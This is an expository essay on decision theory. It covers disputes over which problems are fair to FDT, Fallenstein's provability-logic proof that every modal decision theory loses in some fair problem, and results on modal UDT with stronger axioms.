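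It is also unclear what "depends" should mean in the definition. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that an evidential theorist will read it as evidential dependence and find that evidential decision theory often does better than FDT. A causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz grants that FDT agents may do better in many problems that are fair on some special reading of "depends", but regards that reading as tailored to FDT.

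This seems right as a general claim. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares explain which predictions they think depend on the agent. If a predictor goes only by eye colour, for example, the forecast does not depend on the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent takes both boxes even if blue-eyed people nearly always do the same. But they acknowledge that a full account would need two theories that do not exist yet: one of what would follow if a function had an output that it does not have, and one of when two algorithms are similar. A definition of fairness that relies on this kind of dependence is therefore incomplete too.

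Some narrower definitions of fairness are exact. In the thread *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one participant describes three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: games with a single player, programs that can consult an oracle about which programs halt, and formulas in provability logic, which allow a fully symbolic definition of fairness. That participant had found no such class for ordinary programs. Another doubted the search was worthwhile and suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems agents will actually meet.

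### Better by what measure?

People who agree on which problems to count must still agree on how to score them. Consider a blackmailer who threatens damage of $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer predicts the agent's response and threatens only agents predicted to pay, but has probability ε of mistaking a refuser for a payer. Agents who pay always get the threat and lose $1,000, while agents who refuse lose ε × $1,000,000 on average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, ε is 0.0009, so FDT refuses and loses $900 on average, but it would pay if ε were above 0.001.

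Schwarz objects that an agent who is already holding the letter does far better by paying, since those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the occasions when nobody blackmailed them. Schwarz accepts counting those occasions when deciding which rule an engineer should build into an agent, but not when deciding what the agent should do now.

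A commenter answered that with a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for an FDT agent to receive the letter, and a theory can't lose anything in an impossible case. Schwarz replied that the predictors were only highly reliable, so the case can happen. Schwarz would score theories by their results across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, but admits having no proof that this is the better test. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* said that choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory.

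In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill makes the point with a more violent example. A predictor has simulated the agent. If the simulated agent took the right-hand box, the predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box; otherwise the left-hand box is empty. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and has told the agent in a note that the bomb is there. FDT still takes the left-hand box. MacAskill thinks any theory should choose the better option when the agent knows exactly what each option will bring. MacAskill also finds it a weak claim that FDT gets the most utility in fair problems, while nobody can define which problems are fair. The claim also begs the question, in MacAskill's view, since causal theorists hold that taking both boxes maximizes expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

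Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill in the comments, proposed the updateless standard as the measure, using the problem's own prior. Before the prediction, an agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box even after reading such a note has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of getting the bomb. An agent with the opposite policy will almost certainly pay $100. The first policy is therefore better unless the agent values its life at more than about $10²⁶ ($100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴). MacAskill objected that judging by a prior would make people choose a sandwich they used to expect to like over one they now know they prefer. That doesn't follow, as Demski explained, because the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Demski's measure is clear and doesn't depend on fairness, but someone holding the note has little reason to care about the prior unless they already accept the updateless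 view.

An engineer has more reason to care, because they choose the program before anything happens. But Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that even an engineer can't conclude that one-boxers do better. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same, but a demon fills the opaque one only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so agents who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

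Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, but the definition does separate them. With a perfect predictor, everyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000, while in Newcomb's Revenge two agents can do the same thing and leave with very different sums. An engineer has little reason to care about that distinction. If a program will face one of the two problems, and the chance that it will be Newcomb's is f, a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem is worth more only when f is above about 50.025%. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the rarer problem is less fair.

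### Right for one agent and wrong for another

One can also defend X by denying that its followers face the same problem as followers of rival theories. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two situations might be the same. They are physically equivalent if they offer the same states and actions, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before deciding. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents agree on the probability of every proposition when they decide.

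When a follower of X and a follower of Y meet X's problem, their situations are the same physically and experientially, but differ epistemically if each knows which theory it follows. Suppose X permits only the transparent box. The follower of Y can work this out and be certain that the opaque box holds $2,000 whichever box it takes. The follower of X reasons that if it takes the opaque box, X must permit that choice, so the box is empty. Given that it takes the opaque box, the follower of Y assigns probability 1 to the box being full, and the follower of X assigns 0. If comparing theories requires epistemic equivalence, this problem does not show that Y does better than X.

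This requirement may also rule out Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent and a causal agent who know their own theories can predict their own choices, and can infer from them what the opaque box contains. The evidential agent expects a million and the causal agent expects nothing, so they are not in the same epistemic state. They could face the same problem only if they couldn't predict their own choices. Anyone who uses Newcomb's problem to show that FDT beats causal decision theory would therefore be unwise to use this requirement to defend FDT against Skalse. The requirement is also of little use to someone who has to install a program, because the money in the box in Skalse's problem is the same for every program, whatever the program believes.

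Perhaps X is right to take the $1,000. If it recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing, so it has given the best answer open to it. This is a better defense than saying that a decision can be right without earning the most, as when someone declines a lottery ticket that turns out to win. Skalse notes that the lottery comparison doesn't carry over directly, because the player of X's problem has information from which the contents of the opaque box logically follow.

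Yet the follower of Y who takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. Two agents who have the same goals and the same boxes, and differ only in which theory they follow, should then do different things. Skalse does not see how to spell this out, and suspects that it only repeats the claim that the two agents face different problems.

Soares and Fallenstein had in effect already accepted this kind of relativity. They wanted a procedure that takes a description of an environment *and of one of the agents in it* and identifies the best action available to that agent. Because the agent is part of the input, the answer can differ between agents. The best action available to a follower of X is to take the transparent box, because X's output determines what is in the opaque one. The best action available to a follower of Y is to take the opaque box.

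People disagree over the same question in a case Schwarz calls Procreation. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent reasons that if FDT recommended against having children, it would probably never have been born, so it has children and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father stays childless and happy. A commenter objected that the comparison is rigged because staying childless has different consequences for the two agents. The father follows FDT whichever agent is choosing, much as X stays fixed in Skalse's problem.

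*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that FDT agents could do better in Procreation by following causal decision theory instead. Heighn, who defends FDT, answers that the agent was choosing only whether to have children, not which theory to follow. Heighn seems to be right about an agent in the middle of a decision, because a program can't return a different program's output and still be the same program. A programmer, however, can choose between theories, and as with the ten boxes, it matters whose code the predictor uses. If the boxes depend on the installed program, no program earns more than $1,000. If they depend on X, and X permits only the transparent box, the programmer should install a program that takes the opaque box. Dominance compares programs in environments that are already written, so the $1,000 that X misses counts against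 it, however well X answered the question it was given.

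## A proof in provability logic that every decision theory fails somewhere

Skalse and drnickbone both argued in ordinary English, which left two doubts. There was no agreed definition of a fair problem, and "what the target would do in this very problem" is circular enough that it might not refer to anything. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, dealt with both by turning drnickbone's argument into a theorem in provability logic, which can describe exactly what a proof-searching agent will do. For every decision theory expressible in this logic, Fallenstein constructs a fair problem in which that theory gets the second-best outcome while a simple rival gets the best.

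### Sentences about proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there is no largest prime. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, so we can encode it as a number. "Some number encodes a PA proof of φ" is therefore a sentence about numbers, which logicians abbreviate to □φ and read as "φ is provable". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that □φ can appear in PA's own proofs, whereas "PA proves φ" is something we assert from outside.

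An agent that searches without a time limit for a proof of φ finds one exactly when □φ is true, so a formula containing boxes can describe what such an agent does.

The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ ("not □⊥") means that PA is consistent. Mathematicians generally take PA to be consistent, and the argument below assumes it. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, which is more general, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥.

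Gödel–Löb logic (GL) adds the box to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives its extra principles:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem written as an axiom
- if A is a theorem, so is □A

Robert Solovay showed that this list is complete. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence formed by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked Solovay's proof by computer, along with Gödel's and Löb's. A program can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL, which no program can do for PA.

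The argument also needs the fixed-point theorem, which concerns sentences that refer to themselves. For example, if p is equivalent to ¬□p, then p amounts to "I am not provable", and this equivalence has a solution that doesn't mention p, ¬□⊥. In general, if every p in a formula A(p) is inside a box, there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), where ↔ means "is equivalent to". Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, so the solution is in effect unique. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes an explicit procedure for finding it, and *A primer on provability logic* extends the theorem to several formulas that refer to one another.

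The theorem fails if p may stand outside a box, since no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. With a box, p ↔ □p has the single solution ⊤, by Löb's theorem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this fact for a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will.

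### Agents and universes with slots

In Fallenstein's definitions, a *modal agent* with m actions is a list of m formulas A₁, …, Aₘ without variables, such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. The agent (⊤, ⊥) always takes action 1. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, this agent also takes action 1, but PA cannot prove that it does.

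A *modal universe* is a list of the same kind, U₁, …, Uₙ, where U₁ means that the best outcome occurs, U₂ means that the second-best occurs, and so on. A *modal decision problem* P(a) is a universe with a slot for an agent, much like Slepnev's code for Newcomb's problem with the agent program left blank. A *modal decision theory* T(u) is an agent with a slot for a universe.

A universe may call the agent directly, so a may appear anywhere in P(a). In T(u), however, every u must be inside a box, so the agent refers only to what is provable about the universe and never runs it. This prevents the regress described earlier for Newcomb's problem.

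The restriction also ensures that every theory gets exactly one outcome in every problem. To find it, substitute the problem for u in the theory, which gives T(P(a)). Every u in the theory was inside a box, so every a in T(P(a)) is too. The fixed-point theorem then gives an agent A with A ↔ T(P(A)), unique up to provable equivalence, and the outcome is P(A). Without the restriction, a theory could take action 1 exactly when the best outcome does not occur. In a problem that gives the best outcome exactly when the agent takes action 1, that theory would take action 1 if and only if it did not, which is a contradiction.

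A small theory shows how the calculation goes. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes. Write a for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the best outcome occurs", so that ¬a means action 2 and ¬u the second-best outcome. The theory T searches for a proof that if it takes action 1, the best outcome occurs. If there is such a proof it takes action 1, and otherwise it takes action 2:

a ↔ □(a → u)

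The solution is a ↔ □u. Substituting □u for a on the right gives □(□u → u), which implies □u by Löb's axiom, and the converse is easy. So T takes action 1 exactly when it is provable that the best outcome occurs.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking one box. No deterministic program gets $1,001,000, so the best outcome is $1,000,000, which occurs exactly when a is true. T's action therefore satisfies a ↔ □a, whose solution is ⊤, so T takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

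In the reversed version, the predictor fills the opaque box for agents who take both boxes, so the best outcome occurs exactly when a is false. Then a ↔ □¬a, so ¬a is the sentence "I am not provable" and is equivalent to ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so ¬a is true and T takes both boxes. Although T is crude, it therefore chooses correctly in both of these universes.

### Fairness as a formula

A fair problem gives the same outcome to any two agents who take the same action. In Fallenstein's version, a problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

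(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

where a ↔ b means that agents a and b take the same action. If a never appears inside a box in P(a), this follows from ordinary logic, because P(a) then depends only on which actions are taken. Both versions of Newcomb's problem above pass.

A problem fails the fairness test if it gives the best outcome to agents for whom □a is true. The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1, but PA can prove this only for (⊤, ⊥), so only that agent gets the best outcome. A predictor that fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box is therefore unfair, even though it never checks which decision theory the agent follows.

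This definition avoids Schwarz's question about what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour, because the formula doesn't use that word. But the definition covers only problems that can be expressed in GL.

### The evil problem

Fallenstein's name for the construction is an "evil" decision problem. In outline, it is this program:

```
def P(A):
    if A() == B:          # B is what T does in this problem
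        return second_best
    return best
```

The difficulty is to define B, because P contains B, and B is supposed to be T's action in P. Fallenstein starts with a problem that has two slots, one for the player's action a and one for the target's action b:

- F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b), so the best outcome occurs if the two actions differ.
- F₂(a, b) is a ↔ b, so the second-best outcome occurs if they are the same.
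- Any further outcomes are ⊥ and never occur.

When T itself is playing, the player and the target do the same thing, so B goes in both slots of F and must satisfy B ↔ T(F(B, B)). T's argument appears only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. The evil problem is P(a) = F(a, B), where B is the same formula for every player.

B is T's action in this problem. P(B) is the same as F(B, B), so B ↔ T(P(B)). This condition defines T's action in P, and its solution is unique. F₂(B, B) then gives the outcome for T. It is B ↔ B, which is trivially true, so GL proves that T gets the second-best outcome.

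The problem is also fair, because a appears in P(a) only outside boxes. An agent who follows a different theory but takes the same action as T gets the same outcome.

A rival needs only to act differently from B to get the best outcome. One such rival takes action 2 if B takes action 1, and action 1 otherwise. Written as a list of formulas, it is (¬B₁, B₁, ⊥, …). It provably differs from B, so it provably gets the best outcome. It counts as a decision theory under the definition, although it doesn't use its universe slot. A simpler rival always takes the same action. If T in fact takes action 1, "always take action 2" gets the best outcome, and if T takes any other action, "always take action 1" does.

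So no modal decision theory is dominant, even if only provably extensional problems count. Rival theories have evil problems too. For example, the evil problem for "always take action 1" gives the best outcome to any agent that takes a different action.

For any B, F₁(B, B) is a contradiction and F₂(B, B) is trivially true. When T plays, the formulas in its slot are therefore provably equivalent to (⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …), which describes a universe where the second-best outcome is certain. GL lets us replace provably equivalent formulas with one another, even inside boxes, so we can find B just by working out what T would do if the second-best outcome were going to happen anyway.

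### One case by hand

The small theory T from before takes action 1 exactly when □u is true. If the second-best outcome is certain, u is ⊥, so B is □⊥. This means T takes action 1 in its evil problem only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so T takes action 2.

The evil problem gives the best outcome exactly when ¬(a ↔ □⊥) is true. Four players get the following results:

| Player | Formula for "takes action 1" | Condition for the best outcome | Result |
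|---|---|---|---|
| T | □⊥ | none: it never occurs | second-best |
| Always action 2 | ⊥ | PA is inconsistent | second-best |
| Always action 1 | ⊤ | PA is consistent | best |
| The opposite of T | ¬□⊥ | none: it always occurs | best |

Everyone who takes action 1 gets the best outcome, and everyone who takes action 2 gets the second-best. Newcomb's problem ranks the two actions the same way, and T took action 1 there. T fails here because of how the problem is written. T searches for a proof that if it takes action 1, the best outcome occurs. In this problem that statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, so T finds no proof and falls back on action 2.

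Anyone who assumes that PA is consistent can see that action 1 is better. With this assumption as an extra axiom, T would find the proof and take action 1 in this problem. But T with the extra axiom is a new theory, which has its own evil problem.

### A stronger result about unfair opponents

Barasz and colleagues had already found that optimality is hard to define for programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Their agents, like FairBot, choose their moves based on what is provable about the opponent. Barasz and colleagues state that if two such agents, X and Y, act differently against at least one agent of this kind, some third agent cooperates with X and betrays Y. Since the roles of X and Y are interchangeable, another agent does the reverse.

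This result applies to every pair of agents that ever differ, whereas the evil problem only guarantees each theory at least one superior rival. But the opponents the result relies on can be quite arbitrary. One of them, TrollBot, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X would cooperate with a program that always betrays. An agent playing TrollBot is rewarded or punished for what it would do in a different game, so two agents that make the same move against TrollBot can get different payoffs. Fallenstein's theorem is more useful against someone who defends a theory by considering only fair problems, because the payoff in the evil problem depends only on the action taken in it.

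### What the theorem assumes

A modal theory's only information about its universe is what can be proved about the outcomes. It cannot inspect the text of P, so it cannot distinguish its evil problem from a universe in which the second-best outcome is certain. A real program could read the text, but this would not help a deterministic program any more than it did with the ten boxes.

The theorem also assumes unlimited proof search. T takes action 2 when no proof exists, but a failed search of any finite length doesn't show that there is none. In practice, the program would have to stop at some maximum proof length. Barasz and colleagues say that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length are well known, and that their own results hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. It is less clear how long the proofs must be, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer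 a proof Löb's theorem may require than the proof it starts from.

Time limits suggest a different way to excuse T's failure. To act differently from T on purpose, a rival has to work out what T does and then do a little more computation, so perhaps it wins only because it computes for longer. If so, T should catch up once it is given the rival's choice. T does catch up in the evil problem, where copying that choice makes both players match the target and get the second-best outcome.

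But this remedy fails in a version of drnickbone's Problem 1. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the target would take one box *after hearing that the rival takes both*. Even knowing the rival's choice, the target would get only $1,000 by copying it, because the opaque box would be empty. The target therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the rival takes both and gets $1,001,000. The rival doesn't need to think for longer than the target to win, because always taking both boxes requires no thinking.

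The lack of random choice is a more serious gap. Every formula in GL is either true or false, so a modal agent cannot take an action with probability ½. Barasz and colleagues list replacing provability logic with probabilistic reasoning among their open problems.

Randomisation defeats the most obvious extension of the evil problem, in which the universe runs T once and rewards players who act differently from that run. With two actions, T can do as well as any other player by tossing a fair coin, as in drnickbone's two-box case. The ten-box problem defeats T whatever its probabilities are, but its payoffs jump suddenly, because a tiny change in those probabilities can change which box T is least likely to choose and so move the whole prize to that box.

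Some such jump is necessary. Suppose instead that the average payoff of each action changes only gradually with the target's probabilities. The theorem game theorists use to prove that games have equilibria (a different fixed-point theorem from the one in GL) then guarantees at least one set of probabilities under which the target takes only actions with the highest average payoff. No rival can do better than a target that uses those probabilities, but the theorem provides no general way to compute them.

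## Stronger axioms as a remedy, and where they stop working

Adding the axiom that PA is consistent was enough to make the small theory T choose correctly in its evil problem. Fallenstein then proved that some true axiom does the same for every fair problem, provided the agent searches for proofs more thoroughly than T does.

### Looking for the best provable outcome

The agent in Fallenstein's proof is called modal UDT, and Slepnev devised the original version. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it tries every action in turn:

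```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
        if PA proves "if I take action i, outcome j occurs":
            return i
return 1      # default
```

An ordinary program can't do this search, because it can't always determine that no proof exists. Modal UDT therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always do so. But when GL can express the universe, an ordinary program can compute what modal UDT would do, and Fallenstein published a short one that does this efficiently.

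In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 taking both. The best outcome on the list is $1,001,000, so the agent first looks for a proof that taking one box would bring $1,001,000. Nobody gets that sum in this universe, so such a proof would also show that the agent does not take one box. But the agent would take one box on finding the proof, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, then, no such proof exists. For the same reason, there is no proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. The agent moves on to $1,000,000, finds a proof that taking one box brings it, and takes one box.

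Modal UDT always gets the outcome named in the first proof it finds. It takes the action in the "if" clause, which makes that clause true, and PA proves only truths, so the outcome occurs. The order of the search also prevents the mistake in Demski and Garrabrant's example, where an agent proves that taking $10 would bring it nothing and so takes $5. Modal UDT looks for a way to get $10 before it considers anything worse, and it stops when it finds one.

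Modal UDT still loses in its own evil problem, which gives the best outcome to any program that acts differently from modal UDT. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes. When modal UDT plays, the second-best outcome is certain, so both searches for the best outcome fail, just as the searches for $1,001,000 did. Modal UDT then searches for a proof that action 1 brings the second-best outcome, finds one easily, and takes action 1. The program "always take action 2" gets the best outcome because it acts differently.

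### One axiom for each problem

Every fair problem has a true table that gives the outcome of each action. The table for the evil problem just described has two entries, with action 1 bringing the second-best outcome and action 2 bringing the best.

Fallenstein writes the table as a single formula φ, which states, for each action, what a program that always takes that action would get. Modal UDT can then search for proofs that use φ as an extra axiom. This amounts to looking for PA proofs of "if φ, then …", so the new version is still a modal decision theory.

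For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get. To prove this, let j\* be the best outcome in the table and i\* the first action that leads to it. Every agent takes some action and gets the outcome listed for it, so no agent does better than j\*. It remains to show that the search ends at i\* and j\*.

The agent will find a proof there if it gets that far. If it takes i\*, it acts like the program that always takes i\*, so by fairness it gets the same outcome. By φ, that outcome is j\*. The agent can prove each step because fairness is provable and φ is an axiom.

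The search also can't stop too early. If it found an earlier proof that action i leads to outcome j, the agent would take i and actually get j, because PA and φ are true. Since j can't be better than j\*, it would have to be j\*. But then i would lead to j\* and come before i\*, which contradicts i\* being the first action that does.

With the table as an axiom, the agent solves the evil problem that plain modal UDT fails. It proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes that action.

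The optimality theorem is consistent with the theorem that every decision theory fails somewhere, because it gives an axiom for each fair problem rather than one axiom for all of them. No single axiom φ works for every fair problem, since modal UDT with φ added is a new program with its own evil problem. In the case with two actions and two outcomes, every version of modal UDT with true axioms takes action 1 in the evil problem built against it, for the reasons given above, so "always take action 2" does better than that version there. All these evil problems have the same table and differ only in what an agent must be able to prove to discover it.

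Using the table as an axiom is also somewhat circular, because anyone who knows the table already knows the answer and could install "always take action 2". In this form, the theorem establishes that modal UDT will act on the truth if it has it. Demski and Garrabrant's agent shows that not every proof-searching agent does, but that guarantee doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know the table.

### Axioms that do not mention the problem

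Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein then proved. For any fair problem and any rival modal theory, if PA with a true axiom φ proves which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as the rival.

The proof is similar. If modal UDT reaches the rival's action and outcome in its search, it can prove that taking the same action would give it the same outcome, so it stops there. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof of an outcome at least as good, and it actually gets that outcome. The agent now needs only enough information to determine one rival's action and outcome, not the whole table.

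Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff simplified this further by removing the need to choose an axiom to suit the problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For any formula of GL without variables, some PA+n either proves it or disproves it, and so does every later system. The table φ is a formula of this kind, and it is true, so some PA+n proves it. So for every fair problem there is an n₀ such that modal UDT makes the best choice whenever it uses PA+n with n at least n₀. PA+2 is enough to prove the table for plain modal UDT's evil problem with two actions and two outcomes.

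This result is much more useful, because consistency axioms don't refer to any particular problem. A designer can choose a large n without knowing what the agent will face, and the agent will then do as well as possible in every fair problem whose n₀ is no larger than n. But no finite n is large enough for every fair problem. For example, if an agent uses PA+1000, there is an evil problem whose table PA+1000 cannot prove.

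### Longer thought or better judgement

Christiano's suggestion grew out of the idea that a rival wins an evil problem only by computing for longer than the target. An agent with ten years to think can't be expected to match one with eleven, so losing to such a rival doesn't show poor judgement. Christiano proposed a weaker standard, under which an agent that is told what a competitor does should do at least as well as that competitor in any fair problem.

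Fallenstein objected that drnickbone's argument extends to agents that choose at random, as in the ten-box problem. Christiano replied that this problem doesn't violate the weaker standard either, because a target that is told which box the rival takes also learns where the money is.

But Christiano then found a case that does violate it, the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simulates the target *after* telling it that the rival takes both boxes. The rival still finishes $1,000 ahead.

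This too is consistent with the theorem about rivals, because the theorem requires axioms that prove the rival's *outcome* as well as its action. When the target is modal UDT, its axioms can't prove what the rival gets. Suppose they did prove that the rival gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The target would conclude that it could get the same amount that way, and would take both. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty, the rival would get only $1,000, and the axioms would have proved something false. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can prove what the rival gets and copy the rival's action, but only while the predictor still simulates the old version.

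So Christiano's diagnosis fits the original evil problem better than this one. It also applies only to rivals that win on purpose. "Always take action 2" beats modal UDT without any reasoning. It's fair to call that luck, since the same program loses to "always take action 1" in the evil problem built against it. Luck matters when judging how wisely a program chooses, but dominance compares payoffs, so a lucky win counts as much as any other.

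### The same agent, acting differently

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents. One could instead ask whether modal UDT would have done better by taking a different action. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein writes that this comparison seems to be the one that really matters. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran considered both when they first worked on the theorem, during Easwaran's two-day visit, and chose to compare agents because it looked easier.

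The choice affects what counts as a failure. Modal UDT fails in its evil problem when compared with "always take action 2". But if modal UDT had taken action 2, the target would have too, and modal UDT would still have got the second-best outcome. On this comparison it could not have done better, much as a follower of Skalse's theory X can't get more than $1,000 while following X.

To make the second comparison exact, Fallenstein proposes that an action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the outcome occurs if the agent takes the action, and PA does not prove that the agent won't take it. Without the second condition, any action that PA proves the agent won't take would lead to every outcome. If every action leads to some outcome, modal UDT always takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. Fallenstein calls this result rather trivial, since the definition closely follows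 the way modal UDT chooses.

Modal UDT can also go wrong, as in a problem Fallenstein built with two actions, which can be called "safe" and "risky". The safe action always brings the second-best of three outcomes. The risky action brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it brings the worst. A program that always takes the risky action gets the best outcome, because PA doesn't prove falsehoods about it. But PA proves that if modal UDT takes the risky action, it gets the worst outcome, so modal UDT takes the safe action.

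The proof of that statement uses Löb's theorem, but the reason it holds is fairly simple. Modal UDT can always prove that the safe action brings the middle outcome, so it would take the risky action only if it found a proof in that action's favour. Such a proof could exist only if PA also proved that modal UDT does not take the risky action. So in every situation PA can't rule out where modal UDT takes the risky action, PA has also "proved" that it doesn't, and the risky action brings the worst outcome. Modal UDT has chosen correctly by Fallenstein's definition, but it misses the best outcome, which the program that always takes the risky action gets.

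The optimality theorem doesn't apply here because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent, as well as on what the agent does.

### Two universes that predict by proof

Patrick LaVictoire, another co-author of the FairBot paper, worked out a simpler and more damaging example with Herreshoff. An agent can go left or right, and there are two universes:

- The Left universe gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent goes left.
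- The Right universe gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent goes right.

No modal decision theory wins in both the Left and Right universes, even though "always go left" wins in the Left universe, because PA can prove what such a simple program does, and "always go right" wins in the Right universe.

Suppose PA proves that some modal decision theory T goes left in the Left universe and right in the Right universe. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement of the form "PA proves …" would be true in both universes. A modal decision theory refers to its universe only inside such statements, so T would act the same in both. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, T acts the same in both universes. Since PA also proves that T acts differently in them, it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness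 theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

Extra axioms don't help the agent, because modal UDT with any added axiom of this kind is still a modal decision theory, and the proof covers every modal decision theory. Plain modal UDT, if it tries "left" before "right", wins in the Left universe. In the Right universe it actually goes right, the action that universe rewards, but it doesn't get the good outcome. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would go left. A proof that the agent goes right would therefore show that PA is consistent, so PA has no such proof.

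Neither universe is fair in Fallenstein's sense, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent. A predictor can therefore set a fair problem by running the agent's code, but may not be able to if it forecasts the same choice by reasoning about the code. LaVictoire describes the problems covered by the optimality theorem as truly one-player games, in which the agent proves things about a universe that only runs the agent.

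But an ordinary program could win in both universes, because they are fixed texts. It could read which one it was in, then go left in one and right in the other, and PA could prove what it does just by following its steps. A modal decision theory can't read its universe in this way. The pair of universes is therefore an obstacle to choosing by proofs about outcomes, whereas the ten-box problem defeats any program, however it chooses.

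### A predictor with stronger axioms than the agent

PA can't prove that modal UDT goes right in the Right universe, and giving the predictor stronger axioms doesn't always help. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that PA+100, which has a hundred more consistency axioms than PA, still can't predict some agents that use much weaker axioms.

The agent in that post is an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. The axioms for each search imply that the systems used in earlier searches are consistent, so each search can prove that the earlier ones failed. Some simple universes depend only on the agent's action and on what a predictor with stronger axioms can prove about it. LaVictoire had conjectured that in these universes the predictor would always be right, and that the agent would choose the best action given that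 the predictor is right.

Both conjectures are false, and the counterexamples again involve a choice between a safe and a risky action. The safe action pays 5. In the universe that refutes the conjecture about the predictor, the risky action pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent plays safe, and 0 otherwise. The agent finds no proof that the risky action pays 10, so it plays safe and gets 5. Yet PA+100 can't prove that the agent plays safe. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent plays safe. The agent could check that proof, conclude that the risky action pays 10, and take it. So if PA+100 proved that the agent plays safe, it would also prove its own consistency.

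Exchanging the 10 and the 0 refutes the conjecture about the agent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "risky":
        if PA100_proves('A() == "safe"'):
            return 0
        return 10
    return 5
```

A program that always takes the risky action gets 10, because PA+100 is consistent and doesn't prove that this program plays safe. The escalating agent would need to rule out that PA+100 proves the opposite of what the agent does in order to find that the risky action yields 10. Its first search uses only PA+1, which can't prove that PA+100 is consistent, so the search finds no proof and the agent gets the safe 5.

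Stronger axioms would help in this universe. A version of modal UDT that used PA+101 from the start could assume that PA+100 is consistent, and would take the risky action and get 10. But whoever sets the problem can then give the predictor stronger axioms too, so neither side has a final advantage.

A commenter on the post asked whether an agent could win in both the Left and Right universes if these used PA+100 instead of PA, and decided that it easily could, by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also considered N universes, each rewarding a different one of N actions when PA+M proves that the agent takes it, and suggested that some decision theory would win in all of them if and only if M is at least N − 1.

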